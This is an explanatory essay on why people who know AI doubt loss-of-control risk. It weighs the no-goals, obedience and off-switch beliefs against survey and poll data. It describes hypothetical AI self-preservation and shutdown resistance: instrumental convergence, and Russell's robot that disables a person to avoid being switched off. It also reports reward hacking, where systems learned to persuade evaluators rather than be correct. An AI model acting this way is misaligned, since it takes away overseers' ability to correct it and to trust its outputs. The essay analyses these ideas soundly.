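# Why informed newcomers doubt AI risk: beliefs about agency, obedience and control

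## The three beliefs and the argument they answer

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very hard or impossible. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this worry in the early days of computing, as Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues recall in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Some specialists still call such scenarios implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction.

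Many people who know AI well give little weight to AI risk because they hold one of three beliefs: that AI will have no goals of its own (the no-goals belief), that it will do as people tell it (the obedience belief), or that people can always switch it off (the off-switch belief).

An informed newcomer follows AI, uses it or even builds it, but has not studied alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of whom had at best heard of one of the central ideas in the alignment literature. Their answers fell into two clusters. In the tool view, AI is software without goals of its own, which people direct and can stop. In the agent view, sufficiently capable AI will pursue goals and may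 resist control.

"Newcomer" describes what a person has read, not whether they are right. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, laid out the case for concern with some care and then listed the many gaps she saw in it.

### The argument in four steps

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, without a person's approval of each step. A system is goal-directed if it behaves so as to bring about some outcome across changing circumstances. A thermostat is goal-directed in a very thin sense and a chess program in a richer one; the word implies nothing about consciousness or feeling. The basic argument for loss of control then runs:

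1. People build capable AI systems as agents that pursue goals.
2. Some of these agents have aims that differ from the ones their developers or users intended.
3. An agent with such aims has reason to avoid correction, because people who retrain it or switch it off would keep it from achieving them.
4. People fail to stop it.

This argument condenses a longer one in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which has six premises: (1) powerful agents become feasible; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy; (4) some misaligned agents seek power over humans; (5) the problem grows until humanity has lost all its power; and (6) that outcome is an existential catastrophe. The last premise is a value judgement, and humanity could lose control whether or not it is true.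 Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5% chance that all six would hold by 2070.

Step 3 contains most of the theory. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. Whether an agent's goal is to raise a company's revenue or to cure a disease, it makes no progress while it is off. It has a "reason" to stay on in the same sense that a route planner has a reason to avoid a closed road, which is that no route along that road reaches the destination. Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction, retraining and shutdown by the people responsible for it. Shutdown resistance is behaviour by which a model hinders or avoids a shutdown, whatever the cause. The term applies whether a model blocks a shutdown command because its instructions were muddled or because it is protecting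 a goal.

The probability of losing control by this route is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, because all four steps must hold. Each factor is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps hold. If each factor is 80%, the result is about 41%. Halving any factor halves the result, and the argument fails if any factor is zero.

### Modest and absolute forms

Each belief denies one step, but people hold each of them in two quite different strengths.

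| Belief | Modest form | Absolute form | What the absolute form denies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goals | Many AI systems pursue nothing beyond the task in hand | AI cannot have goals | Step 1: people build capable systems as agents that pursue goals |
| Obedience | Models usually follow instructions | A model cannot do what it was not told to do | Step 2: some agents have unintended aims |
| Off switch | People can stop most AI systems if they notice trouble early | People can always switch off any AI system | Step 4: people fail to stop it |

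No belief in the table attacks step 3 head-on, although a system without goals would have none to protect.

Public statements often take the absolute form. The best-known case is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Fortune (2023) quoted his view that AI "doesn't have goals" because it is not alive, and AIwire's *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quoted him describing AI as code that people build, own, use and control. AI is not alive, but it doesn't follow that it has no goals. A chess program is not alive either, yet it reliably steers towards checkmate against opponents it has never met. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that scepticism of this kind gets far more attention in the media than in academic work. This may be one reason why the absolute and modest forms are so often treated as the same.

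Field's questionnaire also used absolute wording. One statement read "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and another described future AIs as tools without goals or drives. A respondent who thought shutdown would work nearly every time had to round that opinion up or down on a five-point scale. None of the nine statements dealt with obedience.

The modest forms lower the factors in the product, though none to zero, and by less than one might expect, because step 2 is about *some* agents. Suppose that each of 1,000 separately trained agents has a 0.1% chance of acquiring a seriously unintended aim. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. (This assumes independence. Copies of a single model share their flaws, so they would tend to go wrong together or not at all.) Step 2 can therefore be true even if models usually follow instructions.

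The obedience belief is also ambiguous, because a system can do what someone literally told it to do or what that person meant. Grace's example is an advanced AI whose sole objective is to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well for a time, then gather enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society, while still following its instructions literally. The absolute form of the belief therefore blocks step 2 only if it is the stronger claim that AI does what people mean and nothing else.

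"Can" is just as ambiguous in the off-switch belief. Besides being able to cut the power, someone has to notice the problem, have the authority to act and accept the losses from stopping, all before the damage is done.

The difficulty for the no-goals belief is that goal-directedness comes in degrees. Grace's spectrum runs from a thermostat, through one that controls the windows intelligently, to a system that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Between the extremes she places "weak pseudo-agents", which make an outcome more likely without looking for new ways to produce it. Her example is a machine made of a huge number of if-then reflexes that reliably tidies a house but contains nothing that would push it to tidy more effectively. Carlsmith's agents are much further along the spectrum. They make and execute plans based on models of the world,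 a definition that *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) repeats. If the capable systems of the future turn out to be weak pseudo-agents, step 1 would be true on a loose reading and step 3 would mostly fail. A defender of the tool view therefore needs to claim only that capable AI will stay at the weak end of the spectrum, which is much easier to defend than Andreessen's claim that AI can have no goals at all.

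### What one true belief would settle

The three beliefs tend to travel together, but none of them implies another. A few cases show this:

- A translation program that mistranslates has no goals in any rich sense, and it still fails to do what its user asked.
- An agent that faithfully carries out each task it receives is obedient, and it is goal-directed while it works.
- A computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, does exactly what its author wrote and pursues nothing, yet nobody can recall it.
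- In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It pursued an outcome that nobody wanted, and the researchers could have ended it by closing the program.

Obedience guarantees an off switch only if the person who wants the system to stop is the person whose instructions it follows. For example, the developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, cannot recall it after release, however faithfully each copy follows whoever is running it.

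Because the three beliefs are independent, a sceptic needs only one of them. If the absolute form of any one were true, with "told" and "can" in their strong senses, the argument above would fail even if the other two beliefs were false. This is a strength of the sceptical position, but the one belief has to hold for every capable system that anyone builds.

Even then, other dangers would remain. A perfectly obedient AI with no goals of its own would be very useful to someone who wants to do harm, and Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Someone could also instruct a system to escape human control, out of malice or because they believe people should have less control, and an obedient system would try to do it. Bengio and colleagues distinguish these cases from passive loss of control, in which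 people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any AI resisting them.

### From predicting text to taking actions

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. Developers build these models in two main stages.

The first is pre-training. The network receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every fragment that might come next. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the weights so that the fragment that did come next would have had a higher probability. This process repeats across a vast body of text for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, since its training text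 contained both patterns.

Post-training is the later stage, in which developers train the model to follow instructions and complete tasks. They may train it on sample answers, reward answers that human raters prefer, or reward answers that a computer can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. A characteristic fault of training with rewards is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at producing correct answers.

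Once a model is in use, its developer or operator usually gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's requests. The model's instructions therefore come from several parties, who can disagree.

At this point the model only produces text. Ordinary software, which developers call scaffolding, turns it into an agent. Suppose a user asks the agent to repair a website. The scaffolding sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model outputs text that names a tool, perhaps a command to open a file. The scaffolding runs the command, adds the file's contents to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which outputs the next command. The loop continues until the model outputs a final answer or reaches a limit on time or cost.

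The weights don't change during the loop, and each pass through the model still predicts text. People who say that a language model "only predicts the next word" are therefore right about what the network computes. Even so, the whole system can delete a database, because the scaffolding carries out whatever commands it accepts.

An agent's authorised scope is the set of systems it is allowed to use and actions it is allowed to take for its task. For the website repair, that might include the site's code but not the customers' payment records. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

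### Programmed and trained software

Andreessen calls AI "a computer program like any other" in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He is right that it runs on computers, takes input and produces output, and that people own it. But the phrase also suggests that a person wrote each behaviour into the system and could find it there.

Payroll software does fit that picture. A programmer wrote the rule for overtime, and if the overtime is wrong, another programmer can find the faulty line and change it. A language model has no such line, because its behaviour came from billions of weight adjustments that no person made individually. Its developers wrote the training procedure and chose the data and rewards. OpenAI wrote in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

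Developers also cannot yet fully understand what a trained model has learned. Researchers have trained models in which most weights are zero, and they can trace small circuits in these models that do recognisable jobs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that making the weights sparser reduces capability somewhat, and that keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge.

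This weakens one common reason for the obedience belief, that software can only do what a programmer put there. It does not show that trained models disobey or that they have goals. In 2022, Grace guessed that the training methods of the day produced something closer to her reflex machine than to a planner.

The older picture is still accurate for the scaffolding, which people do write line by line. A programmer can impose an old-fashioned rule by leaving the email tool out of an agent's list, because the model cannot call a tool that does not exist. The rule holds until someone gives the agent a general-purpose command line, which it can also use to send email.

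## How many people hold these beliefs

The most direct figures on people who know AI well come from a survey Field published in January 2025. Of the 111 researchers and engineers who responded, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives, and 35% agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly. These two statements are absolute versions of the no-goals and off-switch beliefs. None of the survey's nine statements covered the obedience belief, so it has no matching figure.

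A third is a large minority for statements worded that strongly, but the figure is uncertain because of who answered.

### Field's survey of researchers and engineers

Field emailed 1,090 people who had either a peer-reviewed publication or at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine learning job. Most of them had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The rest included around 100 PhD students, roughly 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. About 10% (111 people) replied, and 87 of them reached the final third of the questionnaire.

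The sample of 111 people was not random, and even in a random sample of that size, a share of 35% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Field writes that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. If so, the tool view is more common among machine learning researchers than in this sample.

The nine statements came from interviews in which Vael Gates put the standard arguments for existential risk to around 100 AI experts in March 2022 and recorded their responses. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and reworded the top nine as statements that people could rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field then sorted the statements using a taxonomy of objections by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Priority objections are that other things matter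 more or that the danger is too far off. Technical objections are that very capable AI isn't feasible or wouldn't be dangerous, and they include both the no-goals and the off-switch statements. A third group contains all other objections. Yampolskiy is a critic of the objections he categorized, and he puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%.

For each of six statements, the table gives the share of all respondents who agreed, followed by the average rating in each profession. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

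| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
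| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The professional groups are very small. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh and the industry averages are all multiples of one-fourteenth, so the groups probably had 7 and 14 people. With so few people in the industry group, the gap between industry and academics on the no-goals statement (3.50 against 3.09) could easily be due to chance.

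The gap on the off switch is much too wide for that. If there were seven safety researchers, their average of 1.29 means that none of them agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Academics averaged close to the middle of the scale. The two groups were only half a point apart on whether future AI will have goals of its own. The specialists in this sample were fairly unsure about goals, but nearly all of them rejected the claim that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI.

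People can also hold one of these beliefs and still take the risk seriously. Since 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 37% thought future AIs will be tools without goals, at least 14% must have agreed with both. They may have been thinking of people who misuse AI. One respondent wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

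The three beliefs were also not the most common reason for doubt. More people agreed that AGI is too far away to worry about than agreed with either the no-goals or the off-switch statement, and only 27% thought that existing machine learning methods could produce AGI. People who expect AGI to be decades away can doubt the risk without having a view about off switches.

### How tightly the beliefs hang together

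Field's two clusters are groups of statements, not of people. Field linked two statements if the correlation between their answers was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. Respondents who agreed that future AIs will be tools also tended to agree that people can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. Those who agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge tended to be more concerned about catastrophe.

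A correlation of 0.25 is modest, since it means that one answer accounts for only about 6% (0.25 squared) of the variation in the other. Some of the correlations were stronger than this minimum, but the tool view is still a tendency in how people answer, and some respondents surely accepted one half of it and rejected the other.

The clusters also correlated with people's views on whether to build AGI. Those who thought developers should build it soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who thought nobody should ever build it. The survey cannot show which view came first. Confidence in the off switch may make people more willing to build AGI soon, but people who want it soon also have a motive to find the off switch reassuring.

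### Familiarity with alignment research

Respondents also rated how well they knew four ideas from alignment research. One was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of everyone else. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, another of the four ideas, 29% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest.

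The abstract of Field's paper overstates how obscure instrumental convergence is. It says 21% had "heard of" the idea, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of instrumental convergence, and the true share also includes anyone in the 63% who had only heard of it.

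Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with alignment research than from disagreement with its premises. The correlations fit several other explanations equally well.

Concern about AI risk could instead lead to familiarity with the subject. Someone who finds the danger credible has a reason to read about it, and someone who thinks an off switch removes the danger does not. A third factor could also produce both. Safety researchers know the vocabulary because of their job, which they chose at least partly because they were worried. Including them in the sample would create a correlation even if reading never changed anyone's mind.

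A rough calculation suggests that profession explains at most part of the gap. About 23% of the sample, or some 26 people, knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, and 15% of them, about four people, agreed with the off-switch statement. None of the seven safety researchers agreed with it. If all seven were among the 26, then four of the other 19 agreed, or 21%, which is still only about half of the 41% among people who did not know the idea. But the whole comparison depends on the answers of about four people.

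Vocabulary is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Most respondents did not know the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. People evidently meet the idea in conversation or films without learning its name, so someone who scores low on the vocabulary questions may still have considered the argument.

Field found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar than the others with machine learning concepts such as Markov random fields. A sceptic could infer that concern comes from not knowing enough engineering, but that would be no better than inferring that doubt comes from ignorance, and for the same reasons. Only the survey's experiment could test causation. Field gave people randomly assigned articles to read, and their opinions barely changed.

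### Reasons that members of the public give

In 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a first survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities' follow-up, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, examined the reasons. The researchers recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and asked them to explain their answers briefly. Two researchers then sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and a comment could count under several.

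The most common reason, given in 36% of the comments, was that other problems mattered more, and many people named climate change. Another 23.4% of comments rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, often without saying why, and 21.6% said that AI was not a threat yet. In 8.8% of comments, people said that humans would keep AI under control, a theme the researchers labelled "control". Another 5% claimed that AI isn't intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough to do harm, which they labelled "not capable".

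The obedience and off-switch beliefs both fall under "control". One person wrote that AI "will only do as programed". Another, who admitted to not fully understanding AI, asked why the computer running a dangerous system "cannot just be shut off". The no-goals belief is closest to "not capable". One commenter in that category gave AI's lack of emotion as a reason it would not want to take over.

8.8% of 342 people is about 30, and 5% is about 17. So the three beliefs were minority reasons even among those who rejected the statement, and fewer than 5% of the full sample of 1,101 volunteered any of them.

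The share of the public who held these beliefs could be higher than 5%, because people who write a sentence or two about their opinion tend to give the first reason that occurs to them. The statement mentioned pandemics and nuclear war, which invited the reply that those were worse. Someone who wrote "climate change is more urgent" might also have been sure that AI can be switched off, but not thought to mention it. A third of people accepted the beliefs when Field presented them, but hardly anyone came up with them when Rethink Priorities left people to think of their own reasons. The samples differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but at least some of the difference between the results must come from the method. Rethink Priorities recommended larger, representative surveys to find out how many people accept particular claims when they see them, such as the claim that AI can do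 nothing unless a human tells it to.

People may also misreport their own reasons. The researchers warn that a stated reason can be a justification people find afterwards for an attitude they already had, and that answering the objection might then not change the attitude.

### What people take AI to be

How a person thinks AI works could make the three beliefs seem obvious or absurd to them. In a Searchlight Institute survey of Americans, 45% wrongly thought that a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database when asked a question, and 21% wrongly thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses.

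The two mistaken pictures of AI, as a database and as a script, lead naturally to the tool view. A database has no goals, and a script does only what its author wrote. If AI worked in either way, the obedience belief would be close to true, and somebody would have put any harmful answer there.

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). About three in ten named chatbots, in general or by brand. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, and 7% named images and videos. Most people who think of a chatbot picture AI as something that sits idle until they type a question and stops when it has answered. This accurately describes a chatbot as its users experience it, but not an agent, which may take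 hundreds of actions between one human message and the next.

Polls in autumn 2026 found that most Americans are worried about AI, even though many hold such misconceptions. In one of those polls, 73% said AI might threaten human survival. The 66% who pictured a database or a script come from a different survey, so the exact overlap is unknown. If both figures held for the same population at the same time, at least 39% of Americans would have both the mistaken picture and the worry. People apparently don't base their opinion of the danger on a theory of how chatbots work.

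### American polls in September and October 2026

Within a few weeks of one another, several pollsters asked Americans about AI and human survival. Warnings from people at AI companies were in the news at the time, so anxiety may have been higher than usual.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of the respondents, 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

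The figures are lower for questions about how likely the worst outcome is. In a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from September 13 to 15, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll from October, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, while 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.

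Between a third and three-quarters of Americans are worried about the survival of humanity, depending on how the question is worded. None of these questions specifies how the disaster would happen. A respondent may be thinking of an AI that escapes control, a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, or a war between countries racing to build AI. Only the first scenario conflicts with the three beliefs.

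Two pollsters distinguished between people using AI to cause harm and AI causing harm on its own. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others.

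Anyone who holds the tool view would choose human misuse, but so would anyone who thinks both dangers are real but misuse is nearer, so the 52% doesn't show how many people hold the tool view. The CBS result suggests that the second group is large, since most of its respondents worried about AI acting on its own, even though misuse worried them more. Quinnipiac's 33% likewise leaves out everyone who fears autonomous agents but fears people more.

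Support for human control is even harder to interpret. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI in the US was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, reported that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. People who fear that control will fail would give that answer, but so would people who are confident that control is easy and expect the government to see to it.

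The polls do give an upper limit on how many people dismiss the threat to human survival because of one of the three beliefs. In the Quinnipiac poll, 25% of adults dismissed the threat, whatever their reason. The actual number is presumably well below this, since many of the doubters in the Rethink Priorities study had other reasons. The limit doesn't apply to people who worry about misuse but discount loss of control, and there could be many of them.

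### Worry and priority

People can also give AI risk little weight without doubting it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted for the magazine The Argument between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In it, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. Exactly 25% of all voters thought extinction likely and did not list AI. Beliefs about AI's goals, obedience or off switches don't explain their attitude, because those beliefs are reasons to doubt the risk, and these voters already accept it. Their attitude is closer to "other priorities", the leading theme in the comments that Rethink Priorities collected, although those commenters had rejected the statement about extinction.

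Many voters worry about losing control of AI, but some more familiar worries about AI are at least as common. When the public affairs firm Narrative Strategies gave 1,033 registered voters a list of concerns, 46% picked "humans losing control of powerful AI systems". The same share picked children's unsafe use of AI, while 48% picked job losses and 59% picked misinformation and scams, the most common concern. Only 4% said they were not especially concerned about AI. In a survey described in Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, voters had to choose whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worried them more, and they leaned towards economic disruption.

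### A Russian poll with a more direct question

The poll with the clearest wording on control comes from Russia. The popular-science site Naked Science and the polling company Russian Field asked 1,800 Russian adults online, from November 3 to 6, 2026, whether fears that AI may escape human control as it develops are justified or exaggerated. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* ("Most Russians called the threat of losing control over AI real", 2026), 18% thought the fears definitely justified and 41% rather justified. (The newspaper gives the total as "more than 60%", but the two figures add up to 59%.) Another 24% thought them rather exaggerated, 7% definitely exaggerated, and 10% could not say.

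Here, the 31% who thought the fears exaggerated at least doubted loss of control specifically. Their reason may be one of the three beliefs, or they may think that AI will never be capable enough. Only 7% chose the strongest position offered.

Among Russians, 68% of those over 60 considered the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. Fortune reported, however, that Americans under 30 expressed more concern about the pace of AI development than those over 60. The questions differ too much to compare the two countries, but it would be unwise to assume that the young people who use AI most are the least or the most concerned everywhere.

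### The questions pollsters have not put

None of these national polls measures how many people believe that AI cannot have goals, that it will do only what people mean, or that people can always switch it off.

A question about the off switch would need to distinguish whether an AI might resist a shutdown from whether people could carry one out. Someone who has never heard of shutdown resistance may still doubt that a company would notice trouble in time, while someone who expects an AI to resist may be confident that engineers can cut the power. Field's statement includes the word "always", so it tests only the absolute form of the belief. Asking how likely people are to stop a misbehaving AI before it does serious damage would separate the modest form from the absolute one.

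The samples are as much of a problem as the questions, because none of these pollsters sampled informed newcomers as a group. Being well informed about AI in the ordinary sense is no longer rare. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of US adults had heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, and that 18% were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots. A pollster could ask such people about goals, obedience and shutdown, and add a few questions to establish what they had read. The Foundation for American Innovation found more optimism about AI among those who use it most, but it asked whether AI would be helpful or harmful. A person can expect great benefits from a technology without thinking that anyone could switch it off.

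## The case that AI will stay a controllable tool

Researchers who have defended parts of the tool view at length mostly make weaker claims than those in the survey statements. Few think that AI cannot have goals or that people can always switch it off, and some are very worried about AI. Their arguments are about what people could build, what training does to a model and how carefully institutions will behave.

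### Intelligence without a will to survive

In January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari told the World Economic Forum that AI agents can acquire a will to survive, and that evolution shows that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) recounts the speech and asks whether a machine can want anything.

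The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun had already rejected this kind of reasoning in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It does not supply the goal.
2. Animals have drives to survive and dominate because natural selection favoured those drives.
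3. AI systems did not go through natural selection.
4. Therefore, AI will serve whatever goals people set for it, without a drive to survive or dominate.

Zador and LeCun point out that even among animals, intelligence does not always come with a drive to dominate. Orangutans are highly intelligent and mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), had similarly argued that people who fear superhuman AI project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, which does not itself supply goals.

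All three premises are plausible, but the conclusion also depends on a fourth, that a drive to survive can come only from natural selection or from a designer who puts it there. The first premise is also less reassuring than it seems, because if intelligence doesn't supply goals, it doesn't supply good goals either.

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online exchange in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, attacked the missing premise. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person.

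Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the chance of a shutdown on the way is ε. If the robot ignores the button, its expected reward is 1 − ε. If it presses the button first, which removes the chance of a shutdown without reducing the reward, its expected reward is 1. Pressing is therefore the best policy for any ε above zero, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct.

LeCun replied that nobody competent would build such a robot without safeguards, just as nobody competent would build a car without brakes. In the example, a designer could subtract a penalty P for pressing the button. The robot's expected reward is then 1 − P if it presses the button and 1 − ε if it doesn't, so it won't press the button when P is larger than ε. LeCun added that the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.

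Zador objected that people might retaliate, which would make attacking them a poor strategy. He added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. But this suggestion supports Russell's argument more than Zador's, because a penalty for pressing the button would not stop the robot from building a force field. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many such exceptions for designers to list, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before making it safe enough.

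Both sides also cited Facebook as evidence. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion, which he took to show that people can correct a bad objective. Russell saw it as a case of people putting the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of users. Both were right, but the example doesn't show whether people could make the same correction to a system able to resist it.

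Russell's example refutes the claim that a drive towards self-protection must come from evolution or deliberate design, but it doesn't show how often real systems will acquire one. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, made this complaint in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*. He thought both sides should have debated how likely it is that an AI's best policy, or the one it learns, will be to seek power.

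The 2019 essay ends with the claim that even in the worst case robots "will remain under our command". Zador and LeCun, who wrote it, claimed less in the exchange. Zador agreed that aligning an AI's values with people's is an unsolved problem, and LeCun accepted that designing good objectives is hard and that there would be mistakes.

### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun still attributes domination to human evolution, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* (2026). But his recent statements put more weight on design. In August 2025, TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"* quoted his proposal to "hardwire" AI systems so that they can only pursue objectives people give them, within guardrails. He calls this objective-driven AI, and its two main guardrails would be empathy and submission to humans.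 The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* gives examples of simpler rules LeCun would add, such as not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

LeCun compares these guardrails to animal instincts. In 2019 he was reassured by AI's lack of instincts, and by 2025 he wanted engineers to build in the right ones. The two positions are compatible, but the second makes safety depend on what engineers do. If they leave the guardrails out or get them wrong, the argument from evolution gives no reason to expect AI to be safe.

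He also has a low opinion of current AI systems. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for AI that is safe by design and "not by fine-tuning", which is how developers make large language models safe. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* says he believes such models are intrinsically unsafe. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience that April that almost no AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions and that this might be dangerous.

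LeCun's confidence that AI will not cause human extinction therefore comes partly from his view that current agents will never be capable enough, not from trust in them. At Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026, he said that language models are very limited and do not lead to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026).

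LeCun's alternative is a system with a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. The system can use these predictions to plan, as the agents that worry Carlsmith do. It would be more goal-directed than a chatbot, so nearly all of its safety would depend on the guardrails.

It isn't clear that engineers can hardwire a guardrail such as empathy. They can write a rule that caps a robot arm's speed, but "submission to humans" needs a definition that covers situations nobody has foreseen. In the 2019 exchange, LeCun said that part of an autonomous system's objective would have to be trainable, so that its handlers could teach it to behave. As with any training, the system might learn something slightly different from what its handlers meant.

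### Bounded services in place of one agent

Russell's robot is a single machine with a single objective. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI need not look like that. He proposed what he called comprehensive AI services:

1. The work people want from AI consists of tasks, and each task can have limits on its time, budget and resources.
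2. A large collection of AI services could perform all of these tasks, including the task of developing new services.
3. Therefore, people could have the full benefits of very capable AI without a single agent that pursues long-term goals of its own.

To develop a drug, for example, a laboratory might use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules and a third to plan trials, while people would choose between the options at each stage. The service that proposes molecules needs no long-term plans. LeCun's remark about the delivered coffee applies to it too, because it has no goal left once its task is over.

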